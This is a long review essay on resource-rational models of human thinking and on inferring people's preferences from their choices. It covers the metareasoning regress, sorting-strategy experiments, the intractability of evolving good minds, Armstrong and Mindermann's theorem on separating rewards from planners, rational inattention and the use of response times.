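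Another approach in philosophy relaxes the standard for stopping. A person may reasonably stop once further deliberation is no longer obviously better than an action already available. Someone who thinks that testing the number would cost between $30 and $70 could then take the $100, since the test is not clearly worth its cost. They would not need to narrow the range first unless doing so were obviously worthwhile. This makes it much easier to stop reasonably after a few steps, but a modeller can predict less, because someone with the same beliefs could also reasonably run the test.

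Thorstad proposes keeping the requirement to choose the best option, but applying it separately to actions, deliberation and metareasoning. At each level, the best option is the one with the highest expected utility among the options at that level. The time and effort spent thinking count against a way of deliberating, but not against the action it leads to. An action can therefore be bad even if a good way of deliberating led to it.

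In one of Thorstad's examples, a traveller wants a hotel room under $150 and within five miles of a conference, with three stars and breakfast. The traveller rejects an excellent $100 room six miles away and books the first room that meets every condition, a mediocre one at the top of the price range. Searching this way may have been sensible because it saved time, but booking the mediocre room was still a mistake.

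The separation between judging an answer and judging the policy behind it matters more in a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Thorstad cites evidence that these people have some sense they might be wrong, and argues that their metareasoning may still be rational. Suppose that checking an answer loses 2 points, a mistake loses 10, and quick answers are wrong one time in ten. Not checking loses only 1 point on average, so the best policy is to trust quick answers, even though it gives the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle. A theory that judged the answer only by the policy behind it would have to call "10 cents" rational.

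This distinction clarifies the claim that anchoring may not be a bias. People can stop adjusting at the best moment and still end up with a biased estimate. But calling their metareasoning rational requires figures that researchers seldom have. For example, if quick answers to such puzzles were wrong three times in ten, people who didn't check would lose 3 points on average, and they should have checked.

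On Thorstad's view, people never have to solve all the levels of the regress together. They face only the levels at which they can do something, probably the first few. They can often handle metareasoning by responding to feelings, such as a sense of being unsure, without any theory of their own thinking. At much higher levels, the best choice may be to do nothing, because any deliberation would take too much effort and be too unreliable. Thorstad thus explains why F(P) can be a proper problem with a best answer, but does not show that people find that answer or even come close to it.

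### Advice and prediction

The regress is a serious objection to some advice. Nobody can follow the instruction "before you think about anything, work out the best way to think about it", because working that out is also thinking. But a person can decide to spend no more than a minute on any choice worth less than $5 and follow this rule without making a further decision each time, even though it may not be the best rule. Thorstad's standards also avoid the regress, because they are ways of judging a decision and do not require anyone to calculate expected utilities before making it.

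A predictive model can match people's behaviour without describing how they deliberate. Lewis and colleagues calculated the best way to read a row of letter strings, but they did not suggest that readers did the same calculation. People's behaviour resembled the optimum, and an argument about endless deliberation cannot refute that result. Mongin allows that someone who only wants accurate predictions may not care whether a principle supports its own use.

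The regress does remove one reason to expect such predictions to succeed. A modeller cannot argue that people work out the best point to stop thinking and so must stop there. This matters most when there is little evidence for the model, as in the bus experiments, which tested only the direction of people's responses to the penalties.

Mongin's dilemma about the higher levels also applies to theorists, especially those who hold that all behaviour is optimal once every cost is counted. It has less force against a modeller who claims only that people handle F(P) well in a particular task, because that modeller can accept that something other than optimisation explains why. Conlisk thinks any escape from the regress will probably need an explanation that doesn't rely on optimisation, and that people might learn how much to think if the right amount stayed the same from one problem to the next.

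## Choosing between strategies: can learning or evolution stop the regress?

If people do not reach good strategies by optimising, learning and natural selection are the obvious alternatives. Lieder and Griffiths rely on both when they contrast their theory with the one the economist George Stigler proposed in 1961, in which people weigh the time they spend comparing prices against the money it saves. Stigler's shoppers have to work out this trade-off themselves, whereas resource-rational people can usually apply a simple rule they already have through evolution or learning.

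Lieder and Griffiths do not expect these rules to be perfect. Keeping a separate strategy for every situation would be too demanding, partly because choosing among so many would be hard, and adaptation itself has limits. People may therefore need rough strategies for choosing strategies, and Lieder and Griffiths call for more research on how close these come to the best choice.

### The value of a computation

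Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to build machines that think for the right length of time. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed giving each possible computation a value:

value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − expected cost of thinking.

Both terms include whatever further computation would be best after the current one. The machine performs the computation with the highest value. When no computation has a value above zero, it stops computing and acts.

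In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues apply this to questions such as whether a share price will rise or fall. A correct prediction earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Each spell of thinking produces one piece of evidence for a rise or a fall. If someone starts with no idea of the odds, one piece of evidence for a rise makes its probability 2/3, so predicting a rise is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point on average.

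Suppose another piece of evidence costs 0.01 points. With probability 2/3 it will agree with the first, which makes the prediction worth 1/2. Otherwise it will disagree, and the prediction will be worth nothing. The average is still 1/3, so the second piece seems to be a waste of 0.01 points. But if the first two pieces disagree, the person can look for a third to break the tie, which makes the prediction worth 1/5. This plan is worth

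2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/5 = 0.40 points,

or 0.067 more than stopping after one piece. It costs only 0.013 on average, because the person needs the third piece a third of the time. Looking for the second piece therefore has a value of at least 0.053.

To find the exact value, the person would have to look ahead through every possible result and every later computation. There are 325 possible tallies for up to 24 pieces of evidence about one question, and about 131 million if the evidence is divided among five options. The definition also leaves out the effort of this calculation, so anyone who tried to follow it exactly would be back in the regress.

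Looking only one step ahead is much easier, but as the example shows, it can lead people to stop too soon. Callaway and colleagues wrote a program that learns from practice how to combine a few easily estimated quantities, such as the one-step value and the value of knowing everything. On problems with two to five options, it averaged 0.654 points, compared with 0.660 for the best possible policy, 0.60 for looking one step ahead, and 0.20 for always thinking as long as possible.

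Good metareasoning can therefore require little computation at the moment of choice. But the program first needed more than 10,000 practice problems, and Lieder and Griffiths's definition of the best strategy does not take this practice into account.

### Predicting how a strategy will perform

Learning is easier if people choose between a few complete strategies instead of deciding on every mental step. Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues, in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, propose that people learn to predict two things about each strategy from features of the problem: the score it will earn and the time it will take. They then use the strategy with the highest

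predicted score − c × predicted time,

where c is the value of a unit of time.

Lieder and colleagues tested this with two ways of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort runs back and forth along the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort puts small groups in order and merges them into larger ones. In two pilot studies with 100 people each, participants carried out one of the methods step by step on a screen. Their times, in seconds, were roughly

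cocktail sort: 19.59 + 0.19 × comparisons + 0.31 × moves

merge sort: 13.98 + 1.10 × comparisons + 0.52 × moves.

The table applies these formulas to three simple lists, counting each swap as one move.

| List | Cocktail sort: comparisons and moves | Time | Merge sort: comparisons and moves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 numbers, already in order | 7 and 0 | **21 s** | 12 and 24 | 40 s |
| 32 numbers, already in order | 31 and 0 | **25 s** | 80 and 160 | 185 s |
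| 32 numbers, in reverse order | 496 and 496 | 268 s | 80 and 160 | **185 s** |

Both methods always produce the right order, so only time matters. A person can predict which method will be faster from the length of the list and a rough impression of its order, without counting the comparisons and moves beforehand.

Computers can use the same features. Lieder and colleagues' program picked the fastest of five sorting methods for 99.99% of randomly ordered lists, compared with 85.3% for an earlier selection method. On lists in reverse order, its success rate fell to 83%, still above the earlier method's 77%.

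### Do people choose this way?

Lieder and colleagues compared their model mainly with three psychological theories. Two of them, SSL and RELACS, hold that people learn a single number for each strategy, based on the rewards it has brought. The third, SCADS, adds separate records for broad types of problem. Combining each theory with three definitions of reward gave nine rival models. In simulations, Lieder and colleagues' model reached 88% of the highest possible sorting speed, even counting the time taken to choose a strategy, while none of the rivals exceeded 30%.

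A model that sorts quickly may not describe people, so Lieder and colleagues simulated 10,000 possible experiments and chose one in which their model and its rivals made clearly different predictions. They taught 100 people both sorting methods on 11 training lists, then showed them 18 new lists and asked which method they would use for each. Cocktail sort was faster on most training lists, so someone who had learned only which method was better overall would keep choosing it.

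Participants chose merge sort for 82% of the long lists in nearly reverse order, but for only 30% of the long lists that were nearly sorted and 27% of the short ones. 83% of participants chose merge sort more often when it was the faster method. The feature-based model had predicted that more than 70% would do so, and the rival models had predicted no such pattern.

This was a good test because the modellers had fixed the predictions in advance and given every model the same training as the participants. The result counts strongly against the idea that people learn only one number per strategy. It is weaker evidence that they learn to predict how long a strategy will take, because someone who understands cocktail sort could imagine running it on a reversed list and see that it would be slow, without having learned anything from how long earlier sorts took.

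People also chose better than the supposedly rational model. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people may have represented the lists better or simulated the methods mentally. Both explanations are reasonable, but they show that the modeller's choice of features is another adjustable assumption. A model that predicts from the wrong features can make good choices look irrational, or choose worse than people can.

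Lieder and Griffiths, in *When to use which heuristic*, applied the same idea to decisions about loans. They asked 120 people to choose the more creditworthy of two companies, using ratings on six criteria. One strategy, take-the-best, goes by the most reliable criterion on which the companies differ and ignores the rest. Another adds up all the ratings, giving more weight to those on more reliable criteria. The two strategies disagreed on all 30 decisions, and each was right on half of them. People who always used one strategy, or switched at random, would be right 50% of the time.

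Participants were right 64.6% of the time, so they were not always using the strategy that worked better on average. But they did not improve significantly over the 30 decisions. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that participants already had some skill at choosing strategies when they arrived. They also allow that participants may have used a single, more complex strategy that suited both kinds of decision, without choosing between strategies.

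There is also evidence that people can switch strategies without new feedback. In 1988 John Payne and colleagues found that people choosing between gambles paid more attention to the most probable outcome when they had only 15 seconds, or when some outcomes were much more probable than others. This fits a feature-based account, but again doesn't explain when or how people learned to switch.

### Evaluating strategies on the spot

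People can learn how each of two sorting methods performs, but learning becomes harder when there are many related strategies. For example, if a game has six colours of tile and each strategy is a rule about which colours to step on, there are already 63 possible rules, too many for a player to try.

In *Strategy selection in complex tasks through adaptive integration*, Mills, Gershman and Tenenbaum (2025) studied a game of this kind. Players crossed a grid of moving coloured tiles while obeying complicated rules about which sequences of colours were allowed. They quickly found simplifying strategies, such as stepping only on red tiles, and switched strategies when the game began to favour others.

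Mills and colleagues compared two explanations of players' behaviour. In the first, players rely on what they have learned from experience and do little further calculation. In the second, they also evaluate some strategies on the spot, and adjust how much they evaluate. The second explanation fitted better. It is also a more realistic answer to the regress than learning alone, because experience can narrow the choice to a few promising strategies and a short evaluation can then deal with whatever is new.

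It also brings back part of the problem that learning was supposed to remove. Something must determine how many strategies a player evaluates and how carefully. If that limit is optimal, the modeller needs to know how much time and effort evaluation takes. A player who keeps to red tiles after the game changes might find evaluation too demanding, or might have learned from earlier games that changes are usually temporary. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by pausing the game after a change, which makes evaluation less demanding without giving the player any new experience.

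### The search that evolution would have to do

The researchers supplied both strategies in the sorting experiment, but people normally have to acquire strategies some other way. Lieder and Griffiths give evolution much of the credit. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue that this only moves the difficulty to evolution, for which finding good strategies is also intractable.

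They define the problem as follows. There is a set S of situations that an organism may face, and a function p that determines how each situation appears to it. Each action has a score m between 0 and 1 in each situation. There is also a class of possible minds, each with a cost. The task is to find a mind C in that class for which

(1/|S|) × Σ<sub>s∈S</sub> m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v<sub>min</sub> and cost(C) ≤ d<sub>max</sub>.

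Here C(p(s)) is what the mind does when situation s appears, and |S| is the number of situations. The first condition requires the mind's actions to score at least v<sub>min</sub> on average, and the second limits the mind's cost to d<sub>max</sub>. A mind that merely does well enough can qualify, because v<sub>min</sub> may be far below 1.

Limits on the mind make the search hard. One mechanism that uses few resources has to serve many situations, so a change that helps in some may do harm in others. The search would be easy if minds could store a separate answer for every appearance, since evolution could then settle on the best action for each one in turn.

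A problem is tractable if some method can solve every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size, such as its square. If the time grows as the square, doubling the size multiplies the time by four and large cases remain manageable, but if each extra item doubles the time, a case with 100 items takes about 10<sup>27</sup> times as long as one with 10. Rich and colleagues call a problem intractable if it is NP-hard or worse. Such a problem is not tractable unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

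A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be tractable. There are about 2.6 × 10<sup>35</sup> ways to arrange 32 numbers, yet a person using merge sort can put them in order by hand in about three minutes. Rich and colleagues therefore need a proof that the adaptation problem is intractable, and they give one by translating a known NP-hard puzzle into it.

In the puzzle, called Exact Cover by 3-Sets, a player has a list of permitted groups of three and must choose groups that include everyone exactly once. An example is seating 30 guests at tables of three when only certain trios get along. Rich and colleagues show how to quickly turn any such puzzle into a question about which mind suits an environment. If evolution had a fast method that always found a suitable mind, that method could also solve every such puzzle quickly, which few expect to be possible.

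The result applies to resource-rational minds and to two rival theories, one holding that people rely on a toolbox of simple rules and the other that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules. By contrast, a mind that considers every option and picks the best is tractable to evolve, because one short program describes the search in any environment. But this shifts the hard computation from evolution to the organism, which would be unable to finish the search in time.

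### What the proof leaves open

Rich and colleagues argue that evolution is subject to the same limits even though it has no goal and works by random variation, because random search cannot reliably solve problems that no tractable method can solve. They say the same of cultural evolution, in which people pass on and improve each other's methods. If they are right, individual learning is limited too, because it is also a process of search.

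But the proof concerns a method that works in every possible environment, and evolution only had to produce methods that worked in the environments that existed. Some cases of an intractable problem are easy. With two sorting methods and three kinds of list, for example, there are only eight ways to assign a method to each kind, and a learner could try them all. Rich and colleagues themselves suspect that the world is "friendly", meaning that it tends to present organisms with tasks they can solve. They call this a direction for research, not yet an explanation.

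The proof also does not show that every modest standard is hard to meet. If an animal that always flees from noises scores 0.4 on average, evolution meets any standard up to 0.4 as soon as it produces such an animal. Selection can also improve a mind for many generations without ever reaching a given standard. A general proof of intractability does not determine how far this improvement can go, which depends on the environment.

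These gaps leave plenty of room for useful adaptation, but a modeller who wants to predict behaviour from the optimum needs people's strategies to be close to the best ones for the task, not just better than their ancestors' were. The modeller can check this for a particular task, as Lieder and colleagues did with sorting, but cannot assume it just because evolution has had a long time to work.

Rich and colleagues think it more plausible that evolution provided only part of the solution and left people able to build their own strategies. Lieder and Griffiths already accept that adaptation has limits, so the two sides are closer than the proof might suggest. They differ mainly over how much the appeal to evolution explains. Players in Mills and colleagues' game quickly worked out a rule about red tiles, which is consistent with either view.

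### The need for a learning history

If adaptation is incomplete, two people with the same goals and the same cognitive costs may use different strategies because they have had different experiences. A modeller then has to specify what each person has learned, which is one more thing they can adjust.

Suppose someone uses cocktail sort on 32 numbers in reverse order, which takes 268 seconds, when merge sort would take 185. Perhaps they have used cocktail sort only on lists that were nearly in order, where it took about 25 seconds, and expect it to be just as fast here. Or perhaps they know how long both methods take but find merge sort more tiring. Cocktail sort would then be the better choice if a second of merge sort were at least 1.45 times as unpleasant as a second of cocktail sort. The choice fits both explanations, so a modeller could conclude either that the person has not adapted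 to reversed lists or that they are choosing optimally.

Lieder and Griffiths's loan paper contains a real example of this freedom. Before running their own experiment, they applied the model to earlier data from Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, whose participants gradually learned whether take-the-best suited the decisions they faced. Lieder and Griffiths represented people's initial beliefs about the strategies with two numbers, which they fitted to the choices the model was meant to explain. The model then fit about as well as SSL, so these data could not show which theory was right.

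Researchers can limit the freedom by controlling the experience. In the sorting experiment, everyone practised on the same kinds of list, and the models received the same practice. Researchers could go further by having the person in the example sort one long reversed list with cocktail sort and then choose again. The person should switch to merge sort if they hadn't known how slow cocktail sort was, but stay with cocktail sort if they found merge sort more tiring. This would be much harder to do for the loan decisions, because people seem to have brought their skill with them, and the modeller would have to reconstruct years of unrecorded experience.

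## Inferring what a person wants when the model of their thinking is free

Lieder and Griffiths did not know what their participants had learned about loans before the experiment, but they knew the participants were trying to pick the more creditworthy company. In value learning, the person's goal is also unknown, and a machine has to infer it from their choices. A resource-rational model can supply the choice likelihood, the probability of the observed choices under each candidate utility function. But a modeller who is free to adjust the model of how the person thinks can also change what the machine infers the person wants.

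### The case for resource-rational choice likelihoods

In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) recommend rational models of cognition to engineers who build machines that interact with people. A forward model predicts what a person will do from their beliefs and wants, and an inverse model infers what a person wants from their actions. Both must be accurate and apply to situations nobody has studied. Expected utility theory applies everywhere, but people often violate it. Lists of biases describe people better, but it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a new setting.

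Machine learning can improve accuracy if there are enough data. A neural network trained on choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles predicted people's choices better than any existing psychological theory. Psychologists' models had won an earlier contest in which there were only 90 pairs to learn from. But a network trained on gambles may do badly on other decisions. Ho and Griffiths argue that resource-rational models can apply to new decisions, as expected utility theory does, and still predict people's mistakes.

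In one study, people chose between three snacks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The model treats each moment of looking at a snack as a noisy measurement of how much the person values it, then calculates where to look next and when to stop. It correctly predicts that people look longer at snacks they value more, because those are the ones that matter to the choice. A modeller who knew how noisy each glance is and how much effort it takes could apply those two numbers to a shelf of thirty snacks. The model would then predict that people overlook most of them, so a machine using it would not conclude that people dislike the snacks they never looked at.

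This is a good reason to prefer such models to a list of biases or to pure random error. But the snack study tested forward prediction, where researchers can compare people's behaviour with how much they value each snack. A machine that has to infer those values from the same behaviour can't make that comparison.

### What a 73% choice reveals

Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time. Under the usual exponential choice rule,

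P(A) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β × d</sup>),

where d is the utility of A minus the utility of B, and β is how consistently the person picks the better option. Rearranging gives

β × d = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

The person may have a preference of 1 and a consistency of 1, or a preference of 10 and a consistency of 0.1. Watching more choices between A and B would give a more exact estimate of the 73% rate, but would not determine either number. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring what travellers want, describes the same problem for whole sequences of actions. Rescaling all the rewards does not change behaviour if the noise is rescaled to match.

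Often this does not matter. If the person also picks B over C 88% of the time, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, provided that β is the same for both choices. A machine that serves only this person can work with these ratios, but they are not enough when consistency may vary. If one flatmate picks curry 73% of the time and the other picks pasta 88% of the time, the second may care more about dinner or may choose more carefully.

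Habit adds another explanation. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, show that a form of the exponential rule is the best policy for someone who pays a price for departing from their habits. If the habit is to choose A with probability h, then

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = ln(h/(1 − h)) + β × d.

Someone with no preference would pick A 73% of the time if that was their habit. Economists get an equation of the same form from rational inattention, a theory in which people choose how much to learn about their options and give up some utility to learn more. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) gives a version in which β is 1/λ, where λ is the utility a person gives up per unit of information. The habit term becomes an initial leaning, which depends on what the person expects before learning anything.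 Someone with a high λ will therefore look inconsistent, even if they are making the best choice they can given the utility they lose by learning.

### Stopping early with health plans

The same ambiguity affects the decision about when to stop thinking. Suppose someone is choosing from a long list of equally expensive health plans. Each plan has a quality score that could be anything from 0 to 1, and the person must read the plan to find out. A full point of quality is worth S dollars to them, and reading a plan costs them c dollars' worth of time and effort. If the best plan so far scores q, reading another will improve on it by (1 − q)²/2 on average, so they should go on reading while

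S × (1 − q)²/2 > c.

If the person always stops at the first plan that scores 0.6 or more, c must be 0.08 × S. Two very different people would follow this stopping rule.

| | Low stakes | High cognitive cost |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a full point of quality | $500 | $5,000 |
| Cost of reading one plan | $40 | $400 |
| Score at which the person stops | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value of a plan scoring 0.9 instead of 0.6 | $150 | $1,500 |

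Suppose a machine that can read every plan without effort finds one that scores 0.9 but costs $600 more. It should recommend this plan to the second person and not to the first, but it cannot tell which of them it is helping from the way they stop reading. The goalkeepers' dives were ambiguous in the same way, because a modeller could explain them with or without assuming that goalkeepers dislike standing still.

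### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and limits. The machine is given the best possible data, which is what the person would do in every situation, and has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce this behaviour.

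The theorem is that every reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann also give three simple pairs of planner and reward function that can be constructed to fit any behaviour. The first three rows below show these pairs for the person who stops at 0.6.

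| Planner | Reward function | What a machine serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 1 point for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else | Keep the person reading plans and stopping at 0.6 |
| Always takes the worst action | −1 point for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else | Get the person to do something else |
| Follows a fixed habit | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
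| Weighs quality against effort | Points for good cover, minus the effort of reading | Find a better plan |
| Reverses the reward function, then weighs quality against effort | Points for bad cover and for tiring reading | Find a worse plan |

All five rows fit perfectly, and more observation cannot help because the machine already has complete information about what the person would do. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. Whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half of the greatest possible under some reward function that behaviour alone cannot rule out.

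The probability of a choice given a utility function is undefined until the modeller assigns probabilities to the planners. This is the critics' complaint about flexibility, applied to inferring the utility function. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, note that a cost function chosen just to make behaviour optimal need not explain it. Such a function is useless to a psychologist as an explanation, but a machine might act on it.

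### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

A preference for simple explanations gives little reason to reject the first three pairs, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behaviour, so a program for the behaviour need be only slightly longer than a program for the pair. A few more lines then turn the behaviour into one of the contrived pairs, for example by defining a reward function that gives a point for whatever the first program would do. The contrived pairs therefore never need a much longer program than the simplest pair that fits.

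They argue that a sensible pair has to contain more, because it must specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to reproduce this difference and count it as an error. People also disagree about what is rational, and change their minds about it, so the behaviour alone does not determine which parts of it are mistakes.

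Armstrong and Mindermann call this last step a conjecture, and the argument depends on it more than it may seem. In the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability. The proof allows the contrived pairs to be longer than the shortest pair by some constant, and a constant of 20 bits would make them about a million times less probable. If the sensible pair happened to be the shortest, simplicity could still select it. The theorem shows that this is not guaranteed, and the conjecture is that it will not happen. The conjecture is unproven but plausible, since centuries of work on rationality have produced no short recipe for separating wants from mistakes.

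The reversed pair in the table's last row is a problem even without the conjecture. A program that minimises losses is about as short as one that maximises gains, so which pair is shorter depends on the programming language, not on the person. The result requires a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single symbol, but they would need to know that answer first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help either, because a fixed habit runs as fast as the behaviour it reproduces.

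### What the theorem assumes

The theorem lets the planner be any function from rewards to behaviour. No psychologist would propose a planner that always takes the worst action, and a resource-rational modeller would consider only planners that balance benefits against costs. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree with ruling the others out, but they argue that this requires a "normative assumption" about what people want or what counts as a mistake. No amount of observed behaviour can confirm such an assumption. People judge one another's wants all the time and often agree, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

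They briefly consider resource rationality as a source of such assumptions. It might show that many biases were optimal in some ancestral environment, but they think this would be extremely difficult to work out and object that it equates human goals with evolution's. The objection applies when a modeller justifies a strategy by its survival value. It has less force against strategies that people learn in pursuit of their own goals, such as the sorting methods in Lieder and colleagues' experiment, though the modeller must then know what each person has learned.

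The theorem also assumes that the machine observes only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only an unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he had one. She calls, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win money and think Bob is probably bluffing, or she may want to flatter him by losing and infer from his confidence that he will win. Someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether she expected to win or lose. To do this with a real brain, they would first have to know which brain activity represented the cards.

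### Changing the stakes or the price of thinking

Once a modeller accepts some assumptions about the planner, experiments can remove particular ambiguities. Suppose an experimenter charges the health-plan reader $20 for each plan they open. Counting effort in dollars, each plan now costs the low-stakes person $60 instead of $40, and they should accept a score of 0.51. For the person with high cognitive costs, the total rises from $400 to $420, so they should hardly change and accept 0.59. The charge thus separates stakes from effort, provided that it doesn't change how tiring reading is and that the person stops at the best point both before and after it is introduced.

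Kristensen and Zhu give a formula that does something similar for the 73% choice:

λ = change in payoff / change in ln(P(A)/P(B)).

Suppose A and B are health plans, and a $500 rebate hidden in the details of A raises the chance of choosing it from 73% to 88%. The log odds of choosing A rise from about 1 to 2, so λ is $500. If the person had no initial leaning, A must have been worth about $500 more to them than B without the rebate. If the rebate had raised the chance to 95%, the inferred difference would have been only about $255. This method requires that the person discover the rebate by reading, because an advertised rebate would also change their initial leaning.

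That leaning is harder to measure. If the person would choose A 60% of the time, averaged over all the payoffs they think possible, the $500 falls to about $300. When people's expectations match the facts, researchers can calculate this average from observed choices. Kristensen and Zhu show that even when expectations may be wrong, enough variation can identify the systematic part of payoffs and information costs, once the researcher fixes a scale. It can also identify the expectations, but if people differ in ways the researcher cannot observe, this requires assuming that their expectations are close to the truth.

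All of this also assumes that people want the rebate. Someone who dislikes money and always acts against their own wants would respond in the same way, so the experiment can measure the strength of a preference but not its direction.

### Assumptions shared across people and tasks

Researchers who cannot run experiments can look for natural variation. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) uses data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The wage changes what a task is worth to workers, and the clarity of its description changes how hard it is for them to find out whether it suits them.

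When a task's description is so clear that information is free, workers differ in the lowest wage they will accept only because their tastes differ. When the description is vaguer, they know less about how much the task would suit them, so those wages are closer together. Wang uses this narrowing to estimate the cost of information. By Wang's estimates, doubling the pay has a much larger proportional effect on whether people take a task at the actual information costs (an elasticity of 0.287) than it would if information were free (0.037). Free information would also raise the share of workers taking a task from 2.6% to 12.9%. A machine that ignored information costs could easily misjudge how much the workers care about money.

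The method separates tastes from information costs without assuming a particular shape for either. But it assumes that tastes have the same distribution whether descriptions are clear or vague, which may be wrong if tasks that are easy to describe are also more boring. It also assumes that workers know that distribution and choose optimally given the cost of information. Wang notes that Brown and Jeon's earlier model of insurance choice, in which people incur an information cost to learn about their likely medical bills, needed more specific assumptions about both tastes and information costs.

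Watching the same person in different surroundings removes another ambiguity, which arises when actions have later consequences. Suppose a commuter walks to a café through a station. Adding 5 points of reward for entering the station and subtracting 5 for leaving it doesn't change the total for any route, so the commuter's behaviour cannot reveal whether these points exist. According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of behavioural data can rule such adjustments in or out, even if the machine knows the choice rule and the consequences of every action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general problems and adds that behaviour also cannot reveal the rewards for situations that never arise.

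The extra points are harmless until the machine can change the consequences of actions. If it could keep the commuter in the station, it would collect 5 points without losing them later. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, cites a proof that what the machine learns will carry over to new surroundings, even if it hasn't identified the whole reward function, as long as actions lead to sufficiently different results in the surroundings it has observed. This helps only when the machine already has the right planner.

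### Response times

The exponential rule assumes a particular pattern of random variation in people's choices. Without such an assumption, a person who picks A 73% of the time may not even prefer A on average. They might like A more by 1 point on 73% of occasions and B more by 5 points on the rest, which would put B ahead by 0.62 points on average.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can reveal which option a person prefers. People tend to decide faster when the difference in value is large, so this person would choose B quickly and A slowly. If A is instead chosen more often than B within every time limit, however short, the person prefers A on average, whatever the pattern of random variation. The proof still assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that people also use hesitation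 to infer the strength of one another's preferences, including when they bargain.

Response times can also help to separate strength of preference from consistency. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold a, which represents the person's caution. If r is the difference in reward between the options,

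P(A) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2 × a × r</sup>)

(P(A) − P(B)) / average decision time = r/a.

The first equation fixes the product of caution (a) and preference (r), and the second fixes their ratio. For someone who picks A 73% of the time and averages 1 second per choice, r is about 0.48 and a is about 1.04. For someone who picks A equally often but averages 4 seconds, r is about 0.24 and a is about 2.08, so the slower person has half the preference and twice the caution.

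The model sets the noise in the evidence to 1. Doubling the noise, the caution and the preference together would leave choices and response times unchanged, so the method measures preference only relative to noise. Sawarni and colleagues also have to subtract the time people spend taking in the question from their response times, which is harder for long texts than for pictures. A resource-rational person would also be more cautious when more was at stake, so slow reading of the health plans could mean either that they are hard to compare or that the choice matters a great deal.

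### Decisions under uncertainty

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that people's wants can be easier to infer when they are unsure what each action will bring than when they know exactly. They study choices between two actions, one of which is right, though the person may not know which.

The surgeon from the start shows why. If a needless operation costs 4 points, the surgeon should operate whenever the probability of cancer is above 29%, and if it costs 6, whenever it is above 37.5%. When the diagnosis is certain, both kinds of surgeon operate on every man who has cancer and on nobody else, so no number of cases will distinguish them. They disagree only about patients in between. To estimate the surgeon's threshold to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to observe

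ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how common patients near the threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 93 decisions give the threshold to within 4 percentage points with 95% confidence, which is enough to tell the two surgeons apart.

The result also covers some people who make systematic mistakes. For example, an emergency doctor might use only blood pressure and heart rate to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If this is known, the machine can recalculate each patient's probability of a heart attack from those two measurements, and the formula still applies. If it is not known which information the doctor uses, the machine can still find the threshold under a further technical condition, but it needs data on more decisions.

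A precise description of the mistake makes this possible. Laidlaw and Russell show that no amount of data will let the machine identify the threshold if it assumes only that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal. A resource-rational model therefore has to specify how people fall short of the optimum, not just claim that they come close to it.

Laidlaw and Russell identify how a person trades one kind of mistake against the other, but not the effort that led the doctor to ignore the other tests. They assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which rules out the reversed reward function. They also assume that the machine knows how often each kind of patient occurs, and that people choose the rule with the highest expected utility from those they consider.

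### Asking people

The quickest way to tell the two health-plan readers apart is to ask whether they would pay $600 more for the better plan. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an answer as more behaviour, which a perverse enough planner could produce from any reward function. But the assumption that people usually try to answer such questions truthfully is easy to state, and most people would accept it.

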